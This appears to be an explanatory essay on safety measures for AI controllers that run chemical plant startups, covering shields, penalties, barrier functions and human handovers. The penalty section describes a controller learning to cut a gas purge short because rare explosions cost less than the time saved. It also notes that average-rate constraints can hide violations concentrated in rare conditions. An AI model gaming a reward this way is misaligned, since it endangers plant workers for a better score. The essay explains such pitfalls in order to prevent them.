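A shield is a program that sits between the controller and the equipment and blocks forbidden commands. It uses a monitor's memory to check each command against the plant's rules. If the controller tries to open a heater's fuel valve seven minutes into a ten-minute purge, the shield keeps the valve shut, regardless of what the controller learned in training.

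For a rule about the controller's own commands, this guarantee requires correct readings, a correctly written rule and no way for commands to bypass the shield, but it doesn't require a plant model. A rule about results, such as a temperature limit, is harder to enforce because the shield has to predict the effect of each action.

Some rules require the shield to act as well as block commands. If a filling column has no outflow by the deadline, for example, the shield has to stop the feed itself. It must also leave the controller at least one safe action at every point, or the startup will stall. One run in *Narrow and Deep* stalled because an agent kept requesting changes after using up the total change it was allowed, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. Telling the controller which rule it would break, and training it with the shield in place, should make such deadlocks rarer.

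### Penalties in training

Engineers can instead subtract points during training whenever the controller breaks a rule. The controller then tries to maximize

reward − λ × violations,

where λ is the size of the penalty. This may teach it to avoid violations, but it does not prevent them.

What a controller learns depends heavily on whether the penalty is for the unsafe action or only for the accident it can cause. Suppose that cutting a purge short earns 2 points for the time saved, and that an explosion in the simulator loses 100. If leaked gas is present in one startup in 100, a short purge earns 2 points and loses an average of 1, so the controller learns to cut the purge short. A penalty of 100 points for every short purge, whether or not gas is present, removes the incentive.

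A stricter version, constrained training, sets a maximum average rate of violations. Durkin and colleagues note in *Safe Deployment* that this method respects the limits only on average over many runs. If only one startup in 1,000 follows a power failure, a controller allowed one violation per 1,000 startups could break the rule every time it restarts after a power failure and still stay within its allowance. The average also covers only conditions like those in training.

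### Barrier functions that change with the mode

A control barrier function keeps a continuously varying quantity inside its limit by slowing it down as it gets close. Engineers define a margin b that is positive on the safe side of the limit and zero at the limit. The controller may choose only actions for which

db/dt ≥ −α·b,

where α is a constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. At each step, a small optimization finds the permitted action closest to the one the AI proposed.

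For a catalytic cracker on standby, the reactor pressure should stay at least 2 psi above the regenerator's, so

b = P(reactor) − P(regenerator) − 2.

If α is 0.5 per minute and the pressure difference is 3 psi, b is 1 and the difference may fall by at most 0.5 psi a minute. At 2.2 psi, it may fall by only 0.1 psi a minute. The difference can approach 2 psi but never fall below it. The main column needs a second barrier function of the same kind.

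The guarantee holds if the plant starts inside the limit, the model correctly predicts how each action changes the pressure, some available action always satisfies the inequality, and the controller measures and acts quickly enough. A worn slide valve could make the model's predictions wrong, because the same steam flow would then produce less pressure than predicted. At Superior, the reactor had no pressure gauge of its own, so nobody could have calculated b reliably.

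A change of mode can break the condition that the plant starts within the limit. In normal running at Superior, the regenerator was 3 psi above the reactor. If the controller switched to the standby limit in that state, b would be −3 − 2 = −5, so the plant would enter standby already in violation. The inequality would then require the reactor pressure to rise relative to the regenerator pressure by at least 2.5 psi a minute, and the steam supply might not be able to raise it that fast.

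The remedy is to let the controller enter a new mode only when the plant already meets that mode's limit, as in UOP's changeover sequence for crackers. An automatic trip can occur whether or not the plant meets the limit, so engineers have to work out separately how the plant will reach a safe margin after each possible trip.

Barrier functions suit pressures, levels and temperatures. They fit a rule such as "no feed before a clean sample" poorly, because the sample has either come back clean or it hasn't, so there is no margin that can shrink gradually. A startup controller would probably need a shield for the order of steps and barrier functions for the quantities that vary within each step.

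The learned controllers in the polymer experiments had weaker protection than either. *Safe Deployment* adds a layer that adjusts each action slightly to lower the predicted cost. In the startup runs, the layer raised the worst score from 73 to 81, while the average fell from 99 to 97. The improvement in the worst run is worth the small loss in the average, but the layer enforces no explicit limits and relies on a cost learned from data, so it cannot guarantee that a run stays safe.

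### Who should run the transitions

The cautious position is to confine AI to steady running and hand transitions back to people. Evidence from working plants supports this, since ENEOS Materials has years of experience with AI control of a running column and nobody has published comparable results for startups. *From Detection to Action* gives another reason for caution with language models, which is that during upsets readings are incomplete, conditions differ from those in training, and a plausible action can be unsafe if it comes too late.

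The months of human review that built trust at Yokkaichi would also be hard to repeat for startups. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months of review covers about 17,000 decisions. The column at Texas City started up 19 times in five years, so six months there would have covered about two startups. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz suggest testing a controller on archived transitions and then in "shadow" trials, where it proposes moves during real startups without carrying them out. At a plant that starts up once a year, a shadow trial would take 20 years to cover 20 startups.

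The opposing argument is that people must take over the plant when it is hardest to run, having lost practice while the AI ran it. Operators at Yokkaichi used to make roughly 35,000 valve adjustments a year. Someone who joined in 2022 may never have controlled that column by hand for a full shift. Experienced operators are also retiring, which Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz give as a reason to automate startups. People made many of the mistakes at Texas City, Institute and Martinez, so returning a transition to them does not make it safe.

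Losing practice is a more serious problem in upsets than in planned startups. A crew knows the date of a planned startup, can rehearse it and can bring in extra staff. Operators also had little startup practice before AI was introduced, and adjusting two valves in steady running does not teach them to fill an empty column. In an upset, the AI may disengage without warning, and the operator then needs the skill they have not been practising because the AI has been doing the work. No published study has measured whether operators at Yokkaichi have lost this skill, though staff there say they have learned new techniques from watching the controller.

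A plant can also combine people, programmed sequences and a learned controller. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* suggests state-based control and automated procedures for managing startup, grade changes and shutdown, alongside AI for analysis and optimization. On present evidence, this is the better division of work. The programmed sequence fixes the order of steps, people check the valves that only they can reach, and a learned controller could adjust rates within a step once it has proved reliable there. People must still deal with failures that the sequence does not cover, so they need practice under this arrangement too.

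### Handing over in time

Any such division involves handovers, and a handover takes time. In the invented column with a 50-tonne limit, the controller has to start closing the feed valve at 46 tonnes. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand the situation and the column gains 2 tonnes a minute, the controller must call for help by

46 − 2 × 10 = 26 tonnes.

Above 26 tonnes, the controller should stop the feed before handing over to the operator. Stopping is not a safe fallback for a cracker on standby, so there the controller would have to keep the steam flowing until the operator confirmed taking over.

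The controller also has to detect when it can't handle conditions without help. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describes such a requirement for the AI that ENEOS and Preferred Networks were developing. The system had to show whether the plant was within the range of conditions the AI had learned, and developers had to limit how often it reported that the plant was within that range when it was not.

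Such a check would flag an empty column immediately if the AI had learned only from a running one. It could miss a hazard that depends on the order of steps, like the one at Institute, where the level and temperature looked familiar minutes before the explosion. The check therefore has to use the monitor's memory as well as the sensor readings.

Operators need that memory too, as the poor shift handovers at Texas City and Institute showed. A controller can display the running total of feed, the time left on each deadline, the interlocks on bypass and the last confirmed position of each hand valve. Operators should also be able to take over without phoning anyone for permission, and should practice doing so. They could practice on the simulator used to train the controller, if its builders have extended it to cover an empty, cold plant.
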